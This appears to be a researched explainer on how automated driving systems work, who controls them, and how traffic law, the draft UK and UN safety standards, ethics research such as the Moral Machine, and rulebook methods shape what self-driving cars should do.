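# What an automated driving system should do, what it will do, and who controls it

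## What an automated driving system is, and four questions about its behaviour

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole job of driving a vehicle, at least under stated conditions, without a person watching the road. Robotaxis are the familiar example. Waymo, the American company with the best-known fleet, began offering rides without a driver in 2020. Far more cars have driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person supervises and remains the driver. "Self-driving" has no agreed definition, and advertisers have used it, or similar terms, for both kinds of system.

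When people ask what a car with an automated driving system "would do", they may want to know what it should do, what it will do, who controls it, or what caused a manoeuvre it has already made. These are separate questions, and good evidence on one can be worthless for another. Knowing roughly how the vehicle works and who can interfere with it makes them easier to keep apart.

### The decision loop

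An ADS drives by repeating a short cycle. Cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings, while other instruments measure the car's own speed and position. Software then has to recognise what is in the recordings, such as a cyclist or an amber traffic light. It predicts where each road user is likely to be over the next few seconds from their recent movement. The part of the software called the planner uses these predictions to choose the car's path and speed for those seconds, and control software turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. By then the scene has changed, partly because the car has moved and other people have reacted to it, so the sensors record it again.

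This cycle has to run fast, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. Mistakes also carry through the cycle. If the software misreads an amber light as green, the planner can work flawlessly and still send the car across. In some newer systems, one trained neural network, called a learned policy, performs most of the steps, which makes it harder to tell which stage a mistake came from.

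Lawmakers describe the same cycle as a list of duties. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, divides the "dynamic driving task" into steering, speed control, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. Prediction is not listed separately and presumably falls under monitoring, which includes preparing a response. The task does not include choosing the destination. The 2022 text also distinguished operational functions, such as braking for a sudden hazard, which take milliseconds, from tactical functions, such as deciding whether to overtake, which take seconds. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), dropped the time scales and instead separates real-time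 control of the car's motion from perceiving, planning and carrying out manoeuvres.

An automated driving system can use stored information, such as maps, as well as live sensor readings. In April 2026 two industry bodies, OICA and CLEPA, asked UN rule-writers to make clear that a system may combine the two (*Clarification of "real-time" as used in definitions of tactical and operational functions*, 2026). An out-of-date map can therefore spoil a manoeuvre, just as a dirty camera can.

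### Levels, conditions and the safe stop

Most of the vocabulary comes from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, which defines six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 both, under the person's supervision. From Level 3 upwards the system does the whole driving task, so only systems at these levels count as an ADS. A Level 3 system can still issue a takeover request, a demand that the person in the car resume driving. A Level 4 system must be able to reach safety without the person taking over, and a Level 5 system would be able to do so under all conditions.

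A level describes the feature that is switched on, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a side street and Level 4 in a car park. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role. SAE assigns roles according to a feature's design, regardless of how people behave, so a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. *Driving Automation Definitions*, on the website Newly Possible, offers an alternative to the numbered levels. It sorts trips by what the person must do, from "you must drive for the entire trip" to a trip on which the person doesn't need to drive and isn't allowed to.

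The levels don't indicate how well a system drives. An older SAE summary, *Automated driving*, describes them as "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system. In simulated town traffic it crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of the average human driver, and it passed 6 of 14 tests of basic competence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may well do much better, but they would also be labelled Level 4.

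Every level below 5 has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the developer designed the system for. For the Autoware tests, the domain was American city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daytime, under sun or cloud. Outside its domain, or after a serious fault, an ADS that cannot hand over to a person should seek a minimal risk condition. The European Commission defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The West Virginia Legislature's *Fully Autonomous Vehicle Act* defines it more loosely and does not require a stop. UN drafts such as GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) instead use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is arguably more accurate, since a car that stops in a live traffic lane reduces some risks and creates others.

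### Who can affect the loop

The developer has the most influence, and exercises nearly all of it before the trip begins. Its engineers write or train the software, set the operational design domain and send out updates.

An occupant's influence depends on the vehicle. Driver assistance must disengage as soon as the driver requests it, according to the role table in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. A robotaxi passenger has much less influence. Riders interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained of having to walk to fixed pick-up points, and one said that passengers can't ask the car to go a little further forward before it lets them out.

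Remote staff may give the vehicle information or suggestions while it drives itself (remote assistance) or, where the rules allow, steer and brake it themselves (remote driving). The European Commission's 2022 regulation permits only assistance. Under it, a "remote intervention operator" may tell the vehicle to make a safe stop or confirm a manoeuvre that the system has proposed at a standstill. California sets licensing and training standards for both remote assistants and remote drivers.

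The fleet operator, often the same company as the developer, sends vehicles out and calls them back. Public authorities can overrule its decisions. Under the rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can close an area to automated vehicles, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The DMV, the state's motor vehicle regulator, can also restrict the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it operates.

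Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that California police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" since 1 July 2026. The notice goes to the manufacturer and has no effect on the manoeuvre that prompted it. An officer can also act on the vehicle directly. The California rules require companies to give emergency crews access to a manual override, and *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, from the trade site OFFICER.com, mentions a Nashville officer who moved a Waymo vehicle that was blocking traffic.

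Of these people, only someone with working driving controls, in the car or at a remote driving station, can replace the loop's output within about a second. The others change its inputs or limits, or decide whether it runs.

### Four remarks about an amber light

An invented car has both a driver's seat and an ADS. It often approaches the same junction at 50 km/h just as the light turns amber, and people who have watched it make four remarks. "It should stop" is a norm. "It stops in 97 of 100 such approaches" is a prediction if the speaker means it to apply to the next approach too. "The driver pressed the accelerator" is about control on one occasion, and "it stopped because the car ahead stopped" is about the cause of one stop.

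The claim that "it should stop" has to rest on traffic law, the developer's specification (a norm precise enough to check behaviour against) or an ethical argument. A German paper, *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (2022), distinguishes two things the remark could mean. "Normverhalten" is the behaviour that legal, social and ethical rules require across situations in general. "Sollverhalten" is the behaviour those rules require in one particular situation, after any conflicts between them are resolved. For example, "stop at amber" is a sound general rule but can be the wrong instruction for a given car at a given distance from the light.

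Traffic engineers have known of such a case, the dilemma zone, for more than six decades. *VISTA-DZ* (2026), a study of how drivers respond to amber, describes it as the stretch of road in which a car can neither stop comfortably before the line nor clear the junction before the amber phase ends. With speed *v*, reaction delay *t* and comfortable braking *b*, a car needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*b* to stop. To clear the junction during an amber phase of length *Y*, it must be no further from the line than *vY* minus the width of the junction and its own length. Suppose that the invented car reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, that amber lasts three seconds, and that junction and car together measure 20 metres. The car then needs about 39 metres to stop, but can clear the junction only from within about 22 metres. At 30 metres it can do neither. If the law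 requires only that a car cross the line before red, it may go on, since it will reach the line in 2.2 seconds. If the law requires it to be clear of the junction by red, it must brake hard or violate the rule. So "it should stop" needs conditions, and a calculation like this one can refute the unconditional version. Counting the cars that run amber lights can't refute it, because a rule still applies when many drivers break it, although common practice may shape the social rules on which a norm draws.

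Anyone can test the figure of 97 in 100 simply by watching more approaches. A hundred approaches is a small sample, so the result is consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 92 to 99 per cent. The figure also applies only to approaches like those observed, with the same software, similar speeds and similar weather. Liu and colleagues point out that systems built on deep learning do not always respond to the same scene in the same way, so they ran each competence test three times and argue for judging such systems by probabilities.

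Their Autoware results include a real counterpart to the invented car. At a yellow light, the system stopped 98 times and drove through 21 times, and the time it needed to reach the line cleanly separated the stops from the passes. Someone who knew this pattern could have predicted each stop, but would have been wrong to infer that the car was stopping where it should, because all 98 stops ended beyond the stop line. The test result would not have corrected this mistake, because Liu and colleagues count a case as a failure only if there is a collision.

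The evidence for "the driver pressed the accelerator" is a record of that one approach. UN recommendations for a driving data recorder, summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, call for time-stamped entries whenever the system switches on or off, leaves its operational design domain or falls back to a safe state. They call for detailed data on the vehicle's motion only around triggering events such as a collision, so an uneventful run through an amber light might leave little more than the on-off entries. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved global rules in June 2026 that require a data recorder in every vehicle with an ADS. One of the instruments, draft UN Regulation 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a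 United Nations notice (2026).

Even a clear record of the pedal may not show who was driving, because pressing it need not transfer control. In a car with driver assistance, the person was the driver all along. The European Commission's 2022 regulation allows a vehicle with both a manual and a fully automated mode to switch between them only at a standstill, so pressing the accelerator at 50 km/h should not make the occupant the driver. Under British law, according to an article on Mondaq, a car travels autonomously when it is "controlled by equipment of the vehicle, not an individual" and nobody is monitoring it with a view to stepping in at once. These definitions do not determine whether going through the light was right. They also do not explain why the car went through, since the planner might have chosen to go regardless of what the driver did.

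"It stopped because the car ahead stopped" is the hardest of the four to check, because it depends on whether this car would have stopped for the light anyway if the car ahead had driven on. A recording of the approach is not enough to determine that. It would help to rerun the same software on the same scene with the car ahead removed, or to examine otherwise similar approaches with no car in front.

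Li, Bao and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Interaction dataset of autonomous vehicles with traffic lights and signs*, when they extracted more than 37,000 encounters with traffic lights from Waymo's published driving data. The data comes in clips of 9.1 seconds, with a reading every tenth of a second. They filtered out cases with a vehicle in front, since that vehicle might explain a stop better than the light did. But their other criteria count a car as interacting with a light if it moves during the clip and its path crosses the stop line, even if it holds a constant speed. That is a reasonable way to collect examples, but it does not show that the light affected how the car drove.

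The invented car's record has the same weakness. If another car had stopped in front of it in most of those 100 approaches, the 97 stops would be a poor guide to what it does when the road ahead is empty.

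## What law, safety standards and ethics require of the vehicle

Traffic law, safety standards and ethics usually require the same thing of a vehicle. They differ when a rule is vague, when a lawful manoeuvre is careless, or when somebody will be hurt whichever way the vehicle goes.

### Turning traffic law into instructions

Dutch traffic law looks like a good candidate for programming. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), Prakken found that it is a small, stable body of mostly concrete instructions that rarely mention a driver's state of mind. Some instructions conflict, but the law itself usually resolves the conflict. For example, drivers must keep right as far as possible, except in a motorway traffic jam, and a police officer's directions override both the rule and the exception. A programmer can store these as separate rules with an order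 of priority, or rewrite the first rule as "keep right unless there is a motorway jam or an officer directs otherwise" and add every other known exception. Prakken regards this part of the problem as essentially solved. He prefers the rewritten form where engineers need to link the car's behaviour to the law that justifies it.

Vague terms are harder because nobody can settle in advance every case they cover. Lawyers call such terms open-textured. For example, the Dutch rule on yellow lights requires drivers to stop unless they are so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. The hypothetical car in the previous section, travelling at 50 km/h and 30 metres from the line, could stop in time by braking at about 4.2 m/s², but comfortable braking is 3 m/s². The rule does not specify the hardest braking that counts as reasonable, so a programmer has to choose a figure.

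Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act broadly forbids endangering or impeding other traffic. In Prakken's analysis, it covers dangerous driving that no specific rule forbids, and it suspends a specific rule when following that rule would cause danger. Every specific rule therefore has an unwritten exception, and no programmer can list every situation in which the exception applies. Prakken also found the relevant Dutch court decisions too few and too inconsistent for software to draw reliable conclusions from them about how to drive.

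Prakken suggests that industry and government could agree on a policy for complying with a vague rule, such as a maximum braking rate at amber, without defining every term in it. That seems right for narrow terms, but with broad ones, leaving a margin of safety under one rule can mean breaking another. Google once capped its cars at 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit, and Californian police stopped one that was doing 24 mph with a queue behind it. California forbids driving slowly enough to impede normal traffic, unless safety or the law requires the lower speed. Prakken thinks the same driving would have violated Article 5 in the Netherlands.

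Perception software has improved a great deal since the 2017 paper, in which Prakken worried that Google's car perceived pedestrians only as moving columns of pixels and might miss a police officer waving at traffic. But better perception does not settle what "reasonably possible" means.

### When obeying a rule is the worse choice

Prakken wants designers to treat the behaviour of automated vehicles as "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed", with legal rules as one influence among several. Drivers commonly break rules in ways most people accept, such as crossing a line they shouldn't to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming, or keeping up with traffic that is moving slightly above the speed limit.

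Safety is a better reason to break a traffic rule when passing a stationary vehicle than when keeping up with fast traffic. A car that waits behind a broken-down lorry blocks the road and tempts the drivers behind to overtake both. Keeping up with fast traffic may reduce overtaking, but it also makes any crash more violent. Prakken calls it socially acceptable but doesn't claim that it is safer. In another of his examples, someone drives safely through a red light to get a wounded person to hospital. A general principle of Dutch law permits this, even though it breaks a traffic rule.

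These examples don't show how often a strictly obedient vehicle creates a danger that a more flexible one would avoid. Flexibility also carries a risk. Unlike a person who misjudges an exception once, a fleet running the same software may repeat the mistake wherever the situation recurs.

Under section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, a driverless vehicle must seek a minimal risk condition if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. It may then propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. The vehicle may be standing in the road while it waits. An expert group that advised the European Commission was more permissive. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), it recommended revising traffic rules where that would make automated vehicles safer, and investigating when such a vehicle might justifiably break one.

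### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" on its own. This means driving to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. The Act also requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety overall.

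A draft appeared on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a public consultation. It sets the standard at "equivalent", the lowest level the Act allows, and proposes ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide for British road users;
2. maintain control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
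4. adapt its driving to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. have a design that takes account of the territory where it will operate.

A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, but it is unclear how much safer. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's research, which found that its vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. That research compares the vehicles with ordinary driving, so it doesn't establish that they meet the careful and competent standard.

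The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions, partly because early fleets will be too small to prove they have met one. This is true at least for deaths. Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was lower. Non-fatal collisions are far more common, so testing a target for them would take less mileage, but official records do not capture all of them.

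The draft relies on observable behaviour instead. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers are. That is plausible, but a vehicle could pass every behavioural test and still fail in a rare situation that no person would find difficult. Some of the 80 respondents to a 2025 call for evidence similarly warned that automated vehicles vary less than people do and so might be consistently wrong in certain scenarios, according to the department's summary, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026).

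Respondents also disagreed about how high the standard should be. Critics thought that matching careful human drivers was unambitious for machines that don't get distracted, and that it implied accepting the present number of deaths. Several pointed to rail and aviation, where the public expects far more safety. Supporters considered the standard realistic, and some developers feared that a higher one would delay deployment and depart from international rules. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the standard and 39% opposed it.

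A smaller group objected that nobody can say what the standard means. They pointed out that case law contains no absolute standard even for careless driving. This seems a more serious problem than how high the standard is set, and raising it wouldn't solve the problem. When the department asked what would characterise a *higher* standard, many of the behaviours people named were ones others had already listed for careful and competent driving. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more definite standard for automated lane-keeping systems: the proficiency of a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

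The wording of the principles has also drawn criticism. Clinch and Chamberlayne, of the law firm Stewarts, object that Principle 6 asks a vehicle only to "seek to" minimise risk. They would require active steps, although they concede that this may be too ambitious for the first vehicles. They also find Principle 7's phrase "being considerate around" vulnerable road users weaker than the standard it is supposed to express. The trade association techUK supports the standard and the reliance on behaviour but wants more guidance on how officials will apply them. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, published in October 2026, the department still had to analyse the responses, and the final statement will need Parliament's approval before it takes effect.

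### The United Nations regulation

The new UN rules on automated driving systems use almost the same phrase, requiring "as a general concept" at least the safety of a competent and careful human driver. The January 2026 draft's rules on conduct were brief. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft provided that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system shall aim to reduce the severity of any unavoidable collision. It set no numerical thresholds. Instead, the manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk, and must keep monitoring its vehicles on the road.

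Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would have each manufacturer explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver is. The manufacturer could compare its system with a model of a reference driver, check it against a list of behaviours, or combine approaches. The guidance doesn't favour any of these options, so two companies could satisfy the same clause with quite different definitions of a competent and careful driver.

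The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that the UN's vehicle forum adopted identical rules for self-driving cars under two treaties on 24 June 2026. Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply the regulation accept one another's approvals. Officials expect the regulation to enter into force in January 2027, when the objection period described in the previous section ends. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada, has no such arrangement. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each signatory is expected to start incorporating the rules into its own law, or to state in writing why it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt the text, though American regulators may still borrow from it.

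### A child in the road in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo vehicle struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child, who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, suffered minor injuries. NHTSA noted that other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby.

Waymo said its vehicle detected the child as soon as they began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A pedestrian's risk of serious injury rises steeply with impact speed. A fully attentive driver is also a demanding comparison. One respondent to the British call for evidence said courts consider a response time of 1.6 seconds reasonable for a human driver.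 A car at 17 mph covers 12 metres in that time, so a driver who took that long to respond would probably have hit the child before braking.

The objection is that the model presumably starts its human driver at the Waymo's speed of 17 mph, whereas a careful driver might already have been going slower on a street with a school, children and a row of parked cars that could hide them.

Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. By a rough calculation, the braking that took the Waymo from 17 to 6 mph would therefore have stopped it from √(17² − 6²), or just under 16 mph. Had it been going slightly slower when the child appeared, it might not have touched them. The model's attentive human, braking equally hard but starting later, would have stopped in time from about 12 mph. These figures treat the child's path as fixed and are sensitive to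 the details. Still, a person who had slowed to 12 mph would have done better than the Waymo did at 17, despite reacting more slowly.

British and Dutch law did not apply in Santa Monica, but it shows that a standard of careful driving covers the choice of speed as well as the reaction to a hazard. Under the Highway Code, drivers should go slowly near schools, and under the draft British principles, a vehicle should predict hazards as well as react to them. Dutch courts are stricter. According to Prakken, they expect motorists to take extra care around obstacles that block the view and to anticipate children's mistakes, and they almost never excuse a driver who hits a child under 14.

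In Waymo's defence, 17 mph is below California's usual limit of 25 mph beside a school when children are present, though cities may post a lower one. Almost any collision looks avoidable at a lower speed in hindsight, and a vehicle that crept past every parked car would impede traffic. The best evidence of whether the vehicle was going too fast would be the speeds at which attentive, law-abiding people drive past that school at drop-off time. Principle 10 of the British draft calls for such data, from unimpaired, undistracted, law-abiding drivers in comparable places. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the vehicle had exercised appropriate caution, given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians. Waymo's comparison doesn't settle that, because it tests the braking and takes the approach speed as given.

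### The Moral Machine

A much better-known ethical question is whom the vehicle should hit if it must hit someone. Philosophers have long discussed the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless somebody diverts it towards one. Awad, Dsouza, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, put a version with self-driving cars on a public website. Each visitor saw 13 scenes in which a car's brakes had failed, and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve, killing different characters in each case. The scenes varied nine things:

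- whether the potential victims were humans or pets
- how many there were
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians
- their age, sex, fitness and social status
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether sparing them required the car to swerve

The site collected nearly 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than elderly ones. Preferences for pedestrians over passengers, and for staying on course over swerving, were much weaker. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

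The sample was very large but self-selected, and young men were over-represented. A more serious problem is that visitors could favour the child or the pensioner but could not ask the car to ignore age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added an option to treat people equally, and most participants chose it. So the original result shows whom people favour when they have to discriminate, but it is weak evidence that they want cars to do so.

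The scenes also assume that the car knows each person's age and occupation and exactly who will die. A real vehicle has only uncertain estimates and a fraction of a second to act. Prakken also objects that Dutch legal cases hardly ever involve such dilemmas, and that the courts mostly ask whether the driver took enough care to avoid dangerous situations. He therefore wants researchers to prioritize careful, anticipatory driving over "moral algorithms". The Santa Monica collision fits his view, since the ethical question there was about the speed of the approach.

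### The German rules on unavoidable harm

Germany has nevertheless legislated for the dilemma. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the federal transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving, and the accident-avoidance clause in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act followed in 2021. Both rule out choosing whom to spare by age, whereas the Moral Machine's participants generally preferred to spare the young.

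| Choice | Moral Machine participants | Ethics commission, 2017 | Road Traffic Act, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or animal | Strongly favoured humans | Human life comes first | Human life comes first |
| Larger or smaller group | Strongly favoured the larger | No offsetting of victims, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | No explicit rule |
| Younger or older person | Strongly favoured the younger | Forbids the distinction | Forbids the distinction |
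| Passenger or pedestrian | Slightly favoured the pedestrian | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved | No explicit rule |

The statute requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering either one person's life or another's, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

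The commission refused to let a vehicle offset victims against one another, but it thought that a general policy of minimising injuries could be acceptable if it lowered the risk for every road user equally. The refusal is in line with a 2006 ruling by Germany's constitutional court. The court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects to save others. A general policy differs in that the manufacturer writes the software before any accident, when nobody knows who the victims will be. A critic could reply that the person the car eventually hits is still sacrificed, even if their risk was low beforehand. The commission also accepted that genuine dilemmas depend too much on the actual situation for anyone to program an ethically unquestionable answer.

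### Would the car sacrifice its passenger?

None of these texts requires a vehicle to kill its passenger to save others. The German commission's rule about uninvolved people comes closest. If passengers count among those who create the risk, a car may not save them by steering into a bystander on the pavement. This limits how the car may protect its passengers, but doesn't require it to drive them into a wall. The British draft says vehicles should seek to minimise risk to both occupants and other road users, without disproportionately increasing it for any group, and gives neither occupants nor other road users priority.

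Courts have been lenient towards human drivers who protect themselves. Prakken describes a Dutch case in which a driver swerved to avoid a deer at night and hit another car. The Supreme Court held that the driver could not be expected to accept a real risk of serious injury to himself. It's doubtful how far this leniency carries over to software, because the engineers who decide in advance how a car will respond are in no danger themselves.

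Public opinion gives developers a reason to be discreet about whom their cars would save. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that 76% of participants in one survey thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants were much less keen to buy such a car for themselves. The same year, Mercedes-Benz safety manager Christoph von Hugo told *Car and Driver* that the company's future cars would save the people inside. Daimler, the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, then denied making any such decision and said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives.

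Neither statement is evidence of what any car on the road now does. Developers have published little about how their deployed software trades a passenger's safety against a pedestrian's, and the software may contain no explicit rule for doing so. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, told *The Guardian* in 2016 that the answer to these dilemmas was almost always to slam on the brakes. At city speeds, braking hard is usually best for both passenger and pedestrian, since a belted passenger will probably survive a hard stop or even a collision that could kill a pedestrian.

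A vehicle can still favour some people over others without any rule about sacrifice. If it moves over to give a cyclist more room, it brings its passengers closer to oncoming traffic, so the distance it leaves affects how the risk is divided between them. To find out how a particular car divides that risk, someone would have to examine its software or test it with cyclists and oncoming vehicles at various distances.

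## How competing requirements are ranked

A car should leave cyclists enough room and keep to its lane, but on a narrow street it can't always do both. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo vehicle in Austin that swerved out of its lane, almost into oncoming traffic, to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Many people would approve of the Waymo's swerve and object to the Tesla's, presumably because they rank a person's safety above keeping to the lane, and keeping to the lane above comfort.

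Somebody has to write such a ranking down precisely before software can apply it or anyone can check behaviour against it. Engineers mostly either put the rules in strict order or give each rule a weight and add up the weighted violations.

### Rulebooks

The best-known way to write down a ranking of requirements is the rulebook, which Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the car-technology firm Aptiv, and used the method on its cars.

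A rulebook compares outcomes, which include the movements of the car and everyone else on the scene. Each rule is a function that gives every outcome a number, which is zero for full compliance and larger for worse violations. The rulebook gives some rules priority over others. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-priority rule that *x* violates less.

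The measure of violation matters because the car will sometimes have to break a rule. If a 45 km/h speed limit were pass or fail, slowing down again after briefly exceeding it would not reduce the violation. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking reduces the violation even when the car can't avoid hitting someone. No outcome counts as impossible or forbidden, so the rulebook can still rank the options when all of them are bad.

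The priorities form a pre-order, which means that two rules can tie or have no ranking relative to each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives examples. Avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly, staying on the drivable surface might tie with respecting the direction of a lane, and the safety of property and the safety of animals might have no ranking. A developer may merge tied rules into one, for instance by adding their violations together, but when two rules are unranked, nobody has decided how they compare.

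If the ranking of rules has no ties or gaps, it orders outcomes lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words. The second rule matters only when two outcomes do equally well on the first, just as the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that finds an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories. Trajectory *a* ends at the obstacle. Trajectory *b* squeezes past without leaving the lane. Trajectories *c* and *d* cross the lane boundary and leave plenty of room, but *d* is longer. For simplicity, three of the four rules are pass or fail here, with 1 marking a violation.

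| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longer than *a* |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longer than *b* |
| *d* | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Blockage has the highest priority and path length has the lowest, so *a* is the worst choice even though it is the shortest. This is true regardless of how the other two rules are ranked.

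Suppose lane keeping ranks above clearance. Among the three remaining trajectories, only *b* stays in its lane, so it ranks first despite its poor clearance. *c* and *d* tie on both lane keeping and clearance, so path length decides between them. From best to worst, the order is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, *b* drops below *c* and *d*, which leave more room, and the order is *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*.

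If the rulebook doesn't rank clearance against lane keeping, *c* still beats *d*, and *b*, *c* and *d* all still beat *a*. But *b* is incomparable with *c* and *d*. It does worse than they do on clearance and better on lane keeping, and the only higher-ranked rule is blockage, on which all three tie. The rulebook therefore allows either *b* or *c*.

Censi and colleagues regard such gaps in the ranking as useful, because a regulator can decide the important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. The car still has to take one path, so the developer must fill the gaps before it drives. Censi and colleagues identify three changes that never reverse a strict preference already in the rulebook: ranking two unranked rules, merging two tied rules, and adding a new rule below all the others. A national authority could therefore publish a base rulebook and let each company refine it with these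 changes.

They also ran nuTonomy's planner with both complete orders, using a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. The planned path stayed in the lane but passed too close to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked first, and it crossed the lane line when clearance did.

The company's production code had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top, as German law does, but considered every other priority open to discussion. They also thought the public and regulators, not engineers, should decide the rules and priorities that concern safety and liability.

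### Adding up the violations

The main alternative is to multiply each violation by a weight and choose the trajectory with the lowest total. In the terms of *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), this amounts to giving all the rules equal rank. The method is simple and quick to compute, but enough small reductions in other violations can outweigh a serious one.

Suppose a developer sets penalties of 100 points for clipping a parked car, 5 for each second of delay, 10 for a hard stop and 15 for holding up the driver behind. A car comes to a gap that is slightly too narrow. If it drives on, it will clip a mirror and incur 100 points. If it stops hard and waits 16 seconds for oncoming traffic to clear, it will incur 80 points for the delay, 10 for the stop and 15 for the driver behind, or 105 in total. A car that minimises the weighted sum will therefore clip the mirror, although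 no single penalty for waiting reaches 100. It would wait if its developer had instead ranked avoiding collisions strictly above the other requirements.

The developer could raise the penalty for a collision to 1,000. The car would then wait for up to 195 seconds, beyond which clipping the mirror would again carry the lower penalty. In practice a planner plans only a few seconds ahead, so it can't include three minutes of delay in one decision. This suggests that large weights work when the smallest violation of the higher rule carries a larger penalty than the most the car could avoid under the lower rules.

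Pass-or-fail rules are easy to put in strict order. Chang and colleagues score trajectories with weights that are powers of two, so four rules get weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking the top rule adds a penalty of 8, which is more than the total of 7 for breaking the other three. The disadvantage is that the score ignores how badly the car broke each rule.

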